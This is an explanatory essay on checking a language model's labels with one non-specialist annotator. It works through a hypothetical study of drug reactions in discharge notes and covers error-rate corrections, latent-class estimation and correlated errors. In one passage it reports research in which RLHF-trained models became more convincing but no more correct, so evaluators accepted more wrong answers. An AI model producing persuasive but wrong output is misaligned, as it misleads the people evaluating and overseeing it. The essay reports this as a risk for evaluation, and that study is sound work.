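# Validating Model Outputs with a Single Non-Specialist Annotator

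## What does it mean for one person to validate a model's labels?

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text, for example to sort court filings by topic, earnings calls by tone, or hospital notes by what went wrong with the patient. Validation means checking whether those labels are right. Researchers usually have people judge a sample, then report how often the people and the model agree. In many studies of specialised fields such as medicine, law and finance, only one person judges the sample, and that person has no training in the field.

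In an invented study, a model reads 200 hospital discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when patients go home, and marks each one yes or no for whether the patient had an adverse drug reaction. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reaction as a harmful, unintended response to a medicine at normal doses. A computer science student opens the 200 notes with the model's answer beside each, accepts 168 answers and rejects 32. The student's paper reports "84% accuracy".

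For *Development of a Pipeline for Adverse Drug Reaction Identification in Clinical Notes*, two researchers independently labelled 988 notes for the presence of an adverse drug reaction. They agreed on 908, and in the final labels, 237 notes (24%) had a reaction. A program that always answered no would have been right on the other 76%. If a similar share of the student's notes contain reactions, 84% is eight points better than always answering no.

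### Labels, rules and what they measure

The student is the annotator, the person who assigns a label to an item or judges whether a model's label is right. A specialist is an annotator with professional training in the field the labels belong to, which the student lacks. The reference label is the label researchers score the model against, whoever produced it. Papers often call it the "gold standard" or "ground truth", which implies that it is correct. Here the reference labels come from the student's ticks and crosses, since rejecting a yes amounts to saying no. If there were twenty categories instead of two, a cross would show that the student thought the model's label was wrong, but not which label the student thought was right.

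Annotators work from a codebook, the written definitions and rules for assigning labels. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2025) presents one for 14 kinds of harm in the notes of elderly Scottish patients. Under its rules, "She slipped but did not fall" gets the label for a fall plus a mark for negation. A note that a patient takes laxatives to prevent constipation gets the constipation label plus a mark showing that the condition does not apply to the patient. Rules this detailed matter when two people have to apply them. Suppose the student's codebook is a single sentence, "Mark yes if the patient had an adverse drug reaction."

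Reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is how far a label captures what the researchers want it to capture. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity, but reliable labels can still be invalid. Suppose researchers looking for drug reactions use the rule "mark yes if the word *reaction* appears". The rule is perfectly reliable because everyone will apply it identically, but it also marks a reaction to strawberries and misses every drug reaction that the doctor described in other words.

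Validity also depends on which question the annotator answered. Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026), in *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*, had GPT-5 infer from transcripts of clinic visits how patients would score their own symptoms on standard questionnaires. One author checked 120 of these answers against the transcripts, including cases where the model declined to give a score, and found every one supported. The model gave a score on about a third of the items, and on those its agreement with patients' own answers was only moderate, with an average miss of 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A score can match the transcript and still be wrong about the patient, because patients do not say everything aloud. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to this, though they acknowledge that their single annotator may have missed some errors. For *CheXTemporal* (2026), a dataset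 of labelled chest X-ray reports, three authors split a sample of cases, with one reviewer per case. They judged whether labels matched the written report, and they state that this does not establish clinical correctness.

The student's study has the same gap. Whether a note describes a drug reaction is a different question from whether the patient had one, and the 84% is evidence about the second only to the extent that doctors recognised the reaction and wrote it down.

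### Blind labelling and output checking

The student judged answers already on the screen, which is output checking. In blind labelling, the annotator labels each item without seeing the model's answer, and the researchers compare the label with that answer afterwards. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used blind labelling in its evaluation. Four oncologists answered questions about cancer patients' records in a purpose-built application that showed them neither the model's output nor one another's responses.

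Showing annotators the model's labels can change the result a good deal. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had online workers tag 200 quotations from community conversations in New York with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some workers saw only the quotation, while others also saw GPT-4's suggested tags. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers then scored GPT-4's tags by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's tags that are right with the share of the right tags it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels from workers who saw only the quotation, and 0.79 against the labels from workers who saw its suggestions as text. GPT-4's tags were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from the change in the reference labels.

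The annotators were paid online workers labelling interpretive themes, and Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might be harder to sway. A yes-or-no question about a drug reaction also leaves less room for interpretation than "reflections on the conversation" does, so the effect may not be the same size for the discharge notes, though its direction probably is the same. People usually choose output checking for speed, but annotators with suggestions took longer per item than those without, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

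Output checking has a further weakness when a model extracts passages from a text, because the checker can't see what the model left out. Chen and colleagues checked 100 questions that GPT-5 had extracted from their transcripts and judged 99 of them genuine, but they did not measure how many questions the model had missed. The student can avoid this problem in principle, because the model gives an answer for every note. In practice, checking a yes means looking for one drug and one symptom, while checking a no requires reading the whole note.

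### Three readings of a disagreement

The student and the model disagree on 32 discharge notes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that when a model's label differs from a human's, the model's label may be wrong, the human's may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow more than one defensible answer. The 32 disagreements could easily include all three cases.

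Suppose one note records that a doctor warned the patient about bleeding on warfarin, a blood thinner. The model marks yes, although the patient did not bleed. The student correctly rejects the answer.

Another note reads: potassium 6.1 on day three, ramipril and spironolactone stopped, potassium 4.4 at discharge. The model marks yes. The student sees some numbers and two drug names, finds no mention of a side effect, and rejects the answer. The student is wrong, because both drugs can raise potassium and the level came down once the doctors stopped them. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* (Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues, 2013), a Dutch study of older inpatients, found that potassium disturbances from these two classes of drug were among the common kinds of preventable harm.

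A third note lists "penicillin (rash as a child)" under allergies. The patient had an adverse drug reaction, but decades ago. The fault lies in the one-sentence codebook, which doesn't specify whether a reaction that old counts, so the model's yes and the student's no are both defensible.

The student's spreadsheet records these three notes identically, as model yes and student no. The notes on which the two agree are no easier to interpret, since both may have missed the same thing. The total of 168 acceptances is consistent with very different levels of model accuracy. If the student never errs, the model is right on 168 notes, or 84%. If the model is right on 190 notes (95%), the student could reach the same total by accepting 162 of those and 6 of the 10 errors. If the model is right on only 140 (70%), the student could reach it by accepting 138 of those and 30 of the 60 errors. Telling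 these cases apart requires the student's true acceptance rate (the share of right answers that the student marks as right) and false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that the student marks as right), and neither can be calculated from the student's own labels.

Checking the list a second time would not help much, because the student would bring the same knowledge and the same reading of the rule. A column of written reasons would help more. A reader could settle the warfarin note by reading it, and would see that the codebook doesn't cover the penicillin question. Somebody who knows the drugs would still have to check the potassium note.

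Annotators do reject good labels in real studies. For *M4FC* (2025), a fact-checking dataset, GPT-4o extracted details such as the date of a claim from published articles, and pairs of online workers reviewed a sample. A label counted as wrong only if both workers rejected it. By that rule, accuracy ranged from 86.2% for claim dates to 99.3% for verdicts. The researchers then checked the whole test set against the articles, found 0.7% of labels wrong or partly wrong, and concluded that the workers had overcounted errors. Because the researchers were checking their own dataset, some of the difference may be due to leniency, but probably not most of it.

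The evidence for the ambiguous case is also good. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three doctoral students label the same texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with the students, and with one another, mostly on the texts that also divided the students. When the team clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among the people and between people and models. A lone annotator gives only one answer per text, so their labels can't show which texts would have divided a group.

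### Too few annotators, or the wrong ones

The student's study has only one annotator, and that annotator is not a specialist. These are separate deficits, because a study can have either one without the other.

In *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), a study of deaths among French heart failure patients, one non-expert corrected 50 clinical notes, and a cardiology expert corrected 10 for comparison. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), a single expert produced all the reference labels for 52 papers using a codebook. The paper lists the risks as fatigue and idiosyncratic choices where reporting conventions differ between disciplines. In *Can nonclinicians classify medication discrepancies as accurately as clinical pharmacists?*, two research assistants sorted mismatches in medication records into types. The myeloma study had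 four oncologists, two per patient.

| | Not a specialist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| **One annotator** | A computer science student checks a model's answers on 200 discharge notes | One expert labels 52 scientific papers from a codebook |
| **Several annotators** | Two research assistants sort medication discrepancies | Four oncologists answer questions about cancer records, two to a patient |

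Adding annotators exposes inconsistency. When two people label the same note differently, either one of them made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and either way the researchers know which notes to check. Guellil and colleagues had a junior doctor and a geriatrician both label 50 pilot notes, and used their disagreements to add examples to the codebook. The junior doctor then labelled 1,581 notes alone, and the two doctors together labelled the 409 notes the team used to test its models.

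Specialists need this as much as anyone. In the Dutch study, a physician and a pharmacist together reviewed patients' charts for harm from drugs. When the same pair reviewed 25 of the cases again a year later, their two sets of judgements agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). When a different physician and pharmacist reviewed the sample, their agreement with the first pair was 0.24. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. An annotator can be consistent from one year to the next and still apply a standard that equally qualified colleagues do not share.

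Adding annotators helps much less when they all lack the same knowledge. The two research assistants matched a pharmacist well across 945 discrepancies, with an alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.81, but alpha fell to 0.31 on the category "Other". In every case behind that low figure, the pharmacist had chosen "Other" and the assistants "omission". A third assistant with the same training would quite likely have chosen "omission" too. Five computer science students could likewise all agree that the potassium note contains no drug reaction, when a specialist would probably find one. But with only one specialist, we couldn't tell whether a colleague would have counted the childhood rash.

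### What makes a label specialised

Some labels in a medical dataset don't need a doctor. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-processing papers describe their annotators, separates tasks that could require specialised knowledge from those that need only common sense, such as rating whether a sentence is fluent or a headline attractive. It also has a middle tier of annotators, like students in a related field. A sharper test is to count a label as specialised when the right answer depends on knowledge that is in neither the item nor the codebook.

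By that test, the same note can raise both kinds of question. Anyone who reads English can tell whether a note mentions a rash, but judging whether amoxicillin caused the rash takes specialist knowledge, unless the doctor wrote down the answer. A good codebook lets a non-specialist answer some questions that would otherwise need a specialist. The student may not know that a "decubitus ulcer" is a pressure injury or that a "PR bleed" is bleeding from the lower gut, but once the codebook explains these terms, the student can label them as well as a nurse could.

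Causes are much harder to write down in advance. Jung and colleagues studied which drug most likely caused the adverse event in reports to the US regulator's database, each listing 2 to 11 drugs. Three clinical pharmacy experts set the reference labels by weighing each drug against each event. Four fifth-year pharmacy students judged the same cases, using drug databases to look up known reactions and how long a drug stays in the body. On average, the students' pick was among the drugs the experts suspected 87% of the time, but this measure is generous because the experts often suspected several. So some of the missing knowledge can be looked up, at least by people who already know what to look for. A computer science student with the same databases would first have to recognize that a potassium of 6.1 is a reason to check them.

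Most of the 200 notes may not pose this problem. The student can probably judge "Developed a rash on amoxicillin, drug stopped" as well as a specialist can, because it requires no pharmacology. The potassium note requires a good deal of pharmacology, but both notes count equally toward the 84%.

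## How do an annotator's errors change a model's measured accuracy?

The student accepted 168 of the model's 200 answers. Some of those answers were right, and others were wrong answers that got past the student. Treating the right and wrong answers separately gives a formula for the share that the student accepts:

> observed acceptance = (true acceptance rate × true accuracy) + (false acceptance rate × (1 − true accuracy))

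Suppose the model is right on 80% of the 200 notes, and the student accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The student then accepts 152 of the 160 right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. That is 168 accepted answers, so the model's measured accuracy is 84%, four points above its true accuracy.

A researcher usually has the opposite problem, because they know the 84% and want the accuracy. Solving the equation for accuracy gives:

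> true accuracy = (observed acceptance − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

With the same rates, the corrected accuracy is (0.84 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40), or 0.80. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where a test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) extends it to human annotators who make mistakes.

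The student's paper contains neither rate. Each of these three pairs of rates would produce the 84%:

| True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | True accuracy | Where the 168 acceptances come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 80% | 152 of 160 right answers, 16 of 40 wrong ones |
| 100% | 50% | 68% | 136 of 136 right answers, 32 of 64 wrong ones |
| 90% | 0% | 93% | 168 of about 187 right answers, none of about 13 wrong ones |

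When researchers know only limits on how often an annotator accepts right and wrong answers, they can calculate a range for the model's accuracy. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives this range for labels from language models, and the same algebra applies to a student's labels. If the student accepts at least 90% of right answers and at most 50% of wrong ones, then an 84% acceptance rate puts the model's accuracy between 68% and 93%. The paper's proof also shows that the ticks alone cannot narrow this range. The limits have to come from another source, such as a batch of notes that a specialist has also labelled.

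The overall acceptance rate always lies between the rate at which the student accepts right answers and the rate at which they accept wrong ones. A student who accepts right answers more often than wrong ones must therefore accept at least 84% of the right ones, give or take sampling error. The model's accuracy could still be high or low, because a student who ticked 84% of the notes at random would produce the same result in either case.

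Lee and colleagues show that wrongly accepted answers raise a model's measured accuracy and wrongly rejected answers lower it, and that the two effects cancel out at one particular true accuracy. For a student who accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, that happens when the model is right 89% of the time. The student would overrate any less accurate model and underrate any more accurate one. A perfect model would score 95%, and a model that was wrong on every note would score 40%.

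It is not enough either to know that the student usually judges correctly. If a model is right on 90% of notes, a student who ticks everything is also right 90% of the time, but would give any model a score of 100%. Choi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they had language models judge one another's answers to exam questions with known answers. The judges were generally accurate on a text-only exam, but several accepted a large share of wrong answers. On an exam that included images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A student's rates could be better or worse, but a false acceptance rate of 40% is plausible.

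### What the margin of error covers

A careful student would add a margin of error and report 84%, plus or minus 5 points. That margin accounts for sampling variation, since another 200 notes from the same hospital would have produced a slightly different number of ticks. But it is calculated as if every tick and cross were correct, so the range of 79% to 89% excludes both the 68% and the 93% in the table, although each fits the student's results exactly.

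Checking more notes can make this worse. With 2,000 notes, the margin falls to about 1.6 points, so the paper would report the model's accuracy as between 82% and 86%. If the true accuracy is 80%, it falls outside that range, although it was within the smaller study's range.

Even if the student's exact rates were known to be 95% and 40%, the corrected estimate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points instead of 5. The correction divides by the gap between the two rates, here 0.55, and Choi and colleagues show that this magnifies the sampling error. In practice, researchers must also estimate the rates from a sample labelled by specialists, which adds uncertainty that having the student check more notes cannot remove.

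### Comparing two models

Researchers often care more about whether one model beats another than about either model's exact score. If the same annotator checks both models' outputs, their mistakes might seem to cancel out.

They partly do, as long as the student treats both models alike. With rates of 95% and 40%, models that are right 80% and 60% of the time score 84% and 73%. The better model still comes first, but a gap of 20 points has shrunk to 11. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the general rule:

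> observed difference = (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) × true difference

Smaller gaps are harder to detect. If each model gets its own sample of notes, the student has to check nearly three times as many notes as a perfect annotator would to tell these two models apart. A true gap of 4 points would appear as about 2, which would be too small to detect with 200 notes.

Measured accuracy is only sure to rank two models correctly if the annotator's error rates are the same for both. Suppose the annotator accepts 95% of right answers from either model, but 20% of model A's wrong answers and 60% of model B's. Model A is right 80% of the time and model B 75%. Model A scores (0.95 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.20), or 80%. Model B scores (0.95 × 0.75) + (0.60 × 0.25), or 86%, which is six points higher than model A even though model B is less accurate.

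Rates like these could easily arise. Model A's errors might be misreadings, such as overlooking the "no" in "no rash", which anyone who reads the note will catch. Model B's might be pharmacology errors, which a student who doesn't know the drugs will tend to miss.

A model's training can also affect how often annotators misjudge its outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgements of models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of. Approval rose after the training, but correctness did not necessarily rise with it. On programming tasks, the share of outputs that evaluators misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On question answering, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general-purpose reward and from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward. Evaluators also accepted a substantially larger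 share of wrong answers. If one person checks both a model and its retrained version, some of the measured improvement may come from answers that are more persuasive but no more correct.

Rankings also change with the judge when the judges are language models. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five models took turns as the only judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. One of the five, Qwen, tied for first when it was the judge, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. On MindEval, which has domain-specific scoring rules, four of the five judges gave the same ranking. Detailed rules may leave less room for a judge's preferences, although *CyclicJudge* also notes that scores on MindEval varied less to begin with.

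### Agreement with a blind annotator

The student could have labelled the notes blind, and the researchers could have counted how often the student and the model agreed. On a yes-or-no question, two labels agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If the student's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, then:

> agreement = (model's accuracy × student's accuracy) + (model's error rate × student's error rate)

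If the student is right on 85% of notes, a perfect model has a measured accuracy of 85%, because each of the student's mistakes counts against it. A model that is also right on 85% of notes, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the student's, scores about 75%. A model that makes exactly the student's mistakes scores 100%, even though it is wrong on 30 of the 200 notes.

This makes an agreement of 84% very hard to interpret, even when we know how good the student is. If the student's and the model's mistakes are unrelated, the formula gives the model an accuracy of almost 99%. If the model instead shares all 30 of the student's mistakes, the 32 disagreements are also model errors, for a total of 62 errors and an accuracy of 69%.

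The model and the student can easily make the same mistake. The note about potassium contains no words like "rash" or "side effect", so a model that relies on such words will miss it, and so will the student. The student would mark the model's wrong answer as correct when checking outputs, and would independently write down the same wrong answer when labelling blind, so the score is the same. Blind labelling stops the model from influencing the student, but it doesn't give the student the knowledge of pharmacology needed to label the note correctly.

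If an annotator makes mostly one kind of mistake, the model can appear to make the opposite kind. Suppose that 48 of the 200 notes contain a drug reaction, and that the student finds all 48 but also marks 12 other notes as reactions by mistake. The student is 94% accurate, but a perfect model will appear to have missed 12 of 60 reactions, or a fifth of them. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, describe this effect in medical testing: if researchers ignore the standard test's false alarms, they overestimate how many cases the new test misses. In their example, a 1971 study made computer diagnosis look worse than it was because the researchers took the physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig also warn against treating a senior clinician as error-free. Using a specialist as the only annotator should therefore make the bias smaller, but it doesn't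 remove it.

### Counting the unknowns

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models, when they assessed tests for diseases without knowing for certain who was ill. It helps to count the quantities a study measures and the unknowns it is meant to estimate.

When the student and the model each label every note yes or no, the notes fall into four groups: yes from both, yes from only the model, yes from only the student, and no from both. The shares of notes in these groups add up to 100%, so they give three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of notes that really contain a reaction, how often the model and the student each miss a reaction, and how often each raises a false alarm.

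Suppose that both labels are yes on 36 notes, only the model's on 20, only the student's on 12, and neither on 132. If the student is always right, 48 notes contain a reaction, and the model found 36 of them and is 84% accurate. If the model is always right, 56 notes contain a reaction, and the student missed 20 of them and wrongly labeled another 12 notes yes. Both cases fit the counts, as do many others in which the model and the student each make some errors.

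With a third rater, researchers can, in principle, work out how accurate all three raters are without anyone supplying a right answer. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, and because the patterns' shares add up to one, they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of notes with a reaction, and two error rates for each rater. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out this count for three diagnostic tests.

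Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates from patient records when the true labels are unknown. Their procedure starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to the better observers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

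A simplified case shows why this works. Assume that each rater is equally good on yes notes and no notes, and call twice a rater's accuracy minus one their *edge*, so that someone who guesses has an edge of 0 and someone perfect has an edge of 1. If the raters' mistakes are independent, the formula for agreement simplifies to:

> (2 × agreement) − 1 = one rater's edge × the other rater's edge

Suppose the model agrees with the student on 84% of notes and with a second student on 75.5%, and the two students agree with each other on 74%. The three products of edges are 0.68, 0.51 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve the model and dividing by the third gives 0.68 × 0.51 ÷ 0.48 = 0.7225, the square of the model's edge. The model's edge is therefore 0.85, and its accuracy is 92.5%. The students' accuracies are 90% and 80%.

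Swapping every yes and no leaves the raters' agreement unchanged, so the same figures would also fit three raters who were wrong as often as the actual raters were right. Researchers therefore have to assume that the raters do better than chance, which usually seems safe.

Hui and Walter showed how to use only two raters by having them rate two groups, one in which the disease is more common than in the other. If the raters' error rates are the same in both groups, the ratings provide six independent numbers for estimating six unknowns. They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. It estimated that 3% of the school district group and 72% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that each test missed about 3% of cases. Among 362 sanatorium patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests had missed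 3.0% and 3.3%.

A study could copy this by taking discharge notes from two wards. But the student would have to be equally reliable on both, which is doubtful if one ward treats elderly patients who take ten drugs each.

### When mistakes are related

All of these methods assume that the raters' mistakes are independent. Among notes that truly contain a reaction, one rater's miss must not make another's more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms on the other notes. Two students with the same gap in their knowledge violate this assumption.

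Suppose the model is right on 99% of notes and each student on 85%. The students mostly make the same mistakes, so they agree with each other on 96% of notes, and each agrees with the model on 84%. Putting these agreement rates into the formula gives the model an accuracy of 85% and each student 98%. This is nearly the reverse of their true accuracies, because the calculation counts the students' agreement as evidence that they are right. Adding a third student with the same gap would make the wrong estimates look better supported.

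Shared errors can also distort estimates of how often language models are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses the Dawid–Skene method to estimate how often models misjudge simple factual statements. Two models can't both be wrong more often than either one is, so the smaller of their error rates should be an upper limit on their shared errors. According to the paper, however, the estimated limit can fall below the rate of shared errors measured against known answers, because models that both accept a false statement appear to be right.

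Independent errors are hard to get in any field. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why medical tests fail together: they may measure the same substance, or they may all be less accurate on mild cases. In the discharge notes, the equivalent of a mild case is a reaction that the doctor recorded only as a change in potassium. Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the independence assumption failed for every model examined. Allowing for related mistakes raised the number of ratings needed per item from three to five.

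Extra raters don't help if researchers assume nothing about how mistakes are related. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that the true share of yes items could then be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever pattern of labels a study observes, because the labels might have no connection with the truth. Researchers need outside evidence about the raters' accuracy to narrow that range.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, assume only that raters' mistakes are independent of one another among texts with similar features, such as length, difficulty or subject matter. Every rater can do badly on hard texts, as long as the measured features capture what makes those texts hard. With more than three raters, their tests can reveal that the assumption is wrong, and their method performed well in a trial where the assumption held only approximately.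 For the students, the relevant feature would be whether a note requires knowledge of pharmacology. A computer-generated numerical summary of the text might capture that, but I wouldn't count on it for something as easy to overlook as a potassium reading.

Statistical assumptions can greatly change an estimate of how often a model agrees with an annotator. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared an image-analysis system with five readers who had marked cell nuclei in breast cancer tissue, to predict how often the system would agree with a new, similarly qualified reader. The system agreed with the existing readers about 55% of the time. The estimate for a new reader ranged from 41% to 65%, depending on the assumptions, including how far the system and the readers tend to share errors.

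### Three annotators, the same 150 texts

Specialists can also differ widely in how readily they apply a label. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, asked psychologists to judge whether news passages and Reddit posts stigmatised people with mental illness. In the third round of labelling, a psychology PhD student joined two annotators from the previous round and marked 66.7% of the texts as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%.

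All three labelled the same 150 texts, so the difference comes from the annotators. The new annotator was doing a doctorate on stigma, so a lack of training in the field is unlikely to explain it. The codebook was not especially vague either, since the team had just added an explicit rule for deciding what counted.

A rough reconstruction from the percentages shows that the new annotator marked most of the texts that each colleague had marked, and more than 60 others that the colleague had not. That pattern suggests a lower threshold for calling something stigma, more than random carelessness. The two returning annotators agreed with each other on only 69% of the texts.

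With only one of the three annotators, the study would not have revealed their disagreement. A program that never marked a text as stigmatising would have scored 33% against the new annotator's labels, and 70% and 75% against those of the other two. A program that marked every text would have scored 67%, 30% and 25%, respectively. Which of these useless programs looks better depends on who labelled the texts.

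The team settled its disagreements by discussion and labelled 87 of the benchmark's 470 texts, or 19%, as stigmatising. GPT-5.5, given only a bare instruction, marked about 57%, which Baes and colleagues interpret as marking too many texts as stigmatising. If the new annotator had supplied all the reference labels, many of the extra texts GPT-5.5 marked would probably have counted as correct.

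## What goes wrong when an annotator knows only part of a field?

Missing knowledge causes errors that follow a pattern, unlike the more or less random mistakes of a tired annotator. If the student doesn't know that ramipril, a common blood pressure drug, can cause a dry cough, the student will tend to misjudge every note in which it did, in the same direction each time.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this by having 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table, a figure that the researchers attributed to an AI, and the rules for what counted as correct. Of the errors the researchers had planted, workers caught 82% of mistyped figures, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category, and 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. Only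 21% of workers accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

Random guessing would be right half the time, so scores of 31% and 21% mean that most workers had a reason for their answer and the reason was wrong. Adding workers would make this worse. A majority vote of five independent workers at these rates would catch a mistyped figure 96% of the time and a conceptual error 18% of the time. All the items came from ten tables, so I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages. But Beck and colleagues chose a task that they thought needed no specialist knowledge, and a discharge note is harder to check.

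### Five notes the student gets wrong

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) presents a list of model errors, built with working scientists, and the scientists' views on which errors would mislead non-experts. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a small open model, Mixtral, answered them from the papers' text. A team of three scientists, a model developer and a human-computer interaction researcher sorted the errors into 20 patterns under seven headings. Ten other scientists then tested the list on answers about their own papers. No non-experts took part, so the views on what would mislead them are the scientists' predictions.

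Suppose the student's model now gives a sentence of explanation with each answer.

An annotator who knows only part of a field may accept a wrong answer because it sounds plausible. Suppose a note reads, "Dry cough since May, chest clear, ramipril changed to losartan." The model answers no and attributes the cough to an earlier chest infection. Coughs do linger, so the student accepts. A pharmacist would recognise the switch, because losartan is a usual replacement when ramipril makes a patient cough. Five of the ten scientists worried about plausible errors of this kind. When one of them asked what a diffractive optic is, the system answered that it works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. Only diffraction is right, but all four are optics terms and would probably reassure a reader who remembers some school physics. In an earlier answer, the system expanded "BVI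 noise", short for blade vortex interaction, as "boundary value problem" and then gave a consistent explanation of the wrong thing.

The researchers ask the model to list every drug reaction in a note. The note describes a rash on amoxicillin, and near the end has the line "Na 121, bendroflumethiazide stopped". The model lists only the rash. The student finds the rash in the note and ticks the answer. The student also reads the sodium line, but doesn't recognise it as a second reaction (bendroflumethiazide, a diuretic, can lower sodium). One scientist worried that people who had not read a paper closely would never know that an answer had ignored an important section.

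Non-specialists sometimes sense that something is missing. When the system described the early testing of a microphone array, the model developer marked the answer as lacking crucial information. The scientist could name the missing test, and also saw a mistake in the order of the tests that the developer had not noticed. In the first round of coding, the developer and the scientists produced 49 error labels, of which 20 were shared, 14 came only from the developer and 15 came only from the scientists. The labels that only the developer produced mostly concerned how the system extracted and processed information, while those that only the scientists produced concerned scholarly quality.

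An annotator may read a technical term in its everyday sense. Suppose a note says "Urine grew E. coli, sensitive to trimethoprim," and the model is asked whether the patient reacts badly to trimethoprim. The model correctly answers no, but a student annotator rejects the answer because they think "sensitive" describes the patient. Laboratories use the word for bacteria that the drug kills, so the same mistake can happen with every note that reports a culture this way. One line in the codebook would fix this, but its author has to know that such an ordinary word needs explaining.

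An annotator who knows part of a field can reject a correct answer because it is unfamiliar. Suppose a clinical note reads "Day 7 of heparin: platelets 240 to 70, new clot in left leg, heparin stopped," and the model attributes the clot to the heparin. The student looks heparin up, reads that it prevents clots, and rejects the answer. But the model is right, because in a small share of patients heparin sets off an immune reaction that lowers the platelet count and causes clots. Somebody who knew nothing about heparin, and didn't look it up, might well have accepted the answer. The 79% of Beck and colleagues' workers who rejected the electricity figure probably made the same kind of mistake.

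An annotator who knows part of a field can miss an error in a note that doesn't look hard. Suppose a note reads, "Fell getting out of bed. BP 142 lying, 108 standing. New this week: tamsulosin." The model answers that the note doesn't describe a drug side effect, and the student checking it agrees, since old people fall. A pharmacist would suspect tamsulosin, a prostate drug that can make blood pressure drop when a patient stands up. The student would know to ask about a line like "QTc 520 ms", but the only strange word in this note is a drug name, so the student doesn't think to ask.

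The student's behaviour may not reveal this last mistake. The workers who checked emissions figures spent an average of 55 seconds on each item, whether they got it right or wrong. Specialists have the problem too. Only one of the ten scientists set out to check whether the system's references were real, but many more found invented details in the references once the researchers gave them a list of things to look for.

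### What people think to check

An annotator can only catch an error they are looking for. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared what experts, lay people and language models look for. They gave five dietitians and five mathematics teachers three requests each from their own field, such as advice on losing weight or a hint for a half-solved equation, and asked them to write criteria for a good answer. Ten lay people who had consulted a dietitian or a tutor did the same, as did five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of them wrote criteria before seeing any answers, then revised them after reading three.

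The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria each on the safety of a diet before seeing any answers and another 2.0 afterwards, while the lay users wrote none at either stage. In mathematics, the teachers wrote about whether the concepts and the mathematical language were right, and the lay users wrote about neither. For weight loss, one dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting in advance, while a lay user asked for examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. The lay users were careful in other areas, writing about as many criteria on dietary information as the dietitians did. Before seeing any answers, they also asked for clear layout, which no dietitian or teacher had mentioned. They were judging whether an answer would be useful to them, which is reasonable but different from judging whether it was safe.

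The groups were small, and someone who fails to write down a safety rule might still reject a dangerous diet. But if the student both writes and applies the codebook, whatever the student didn't think of will be missing from the codebook and the labels.

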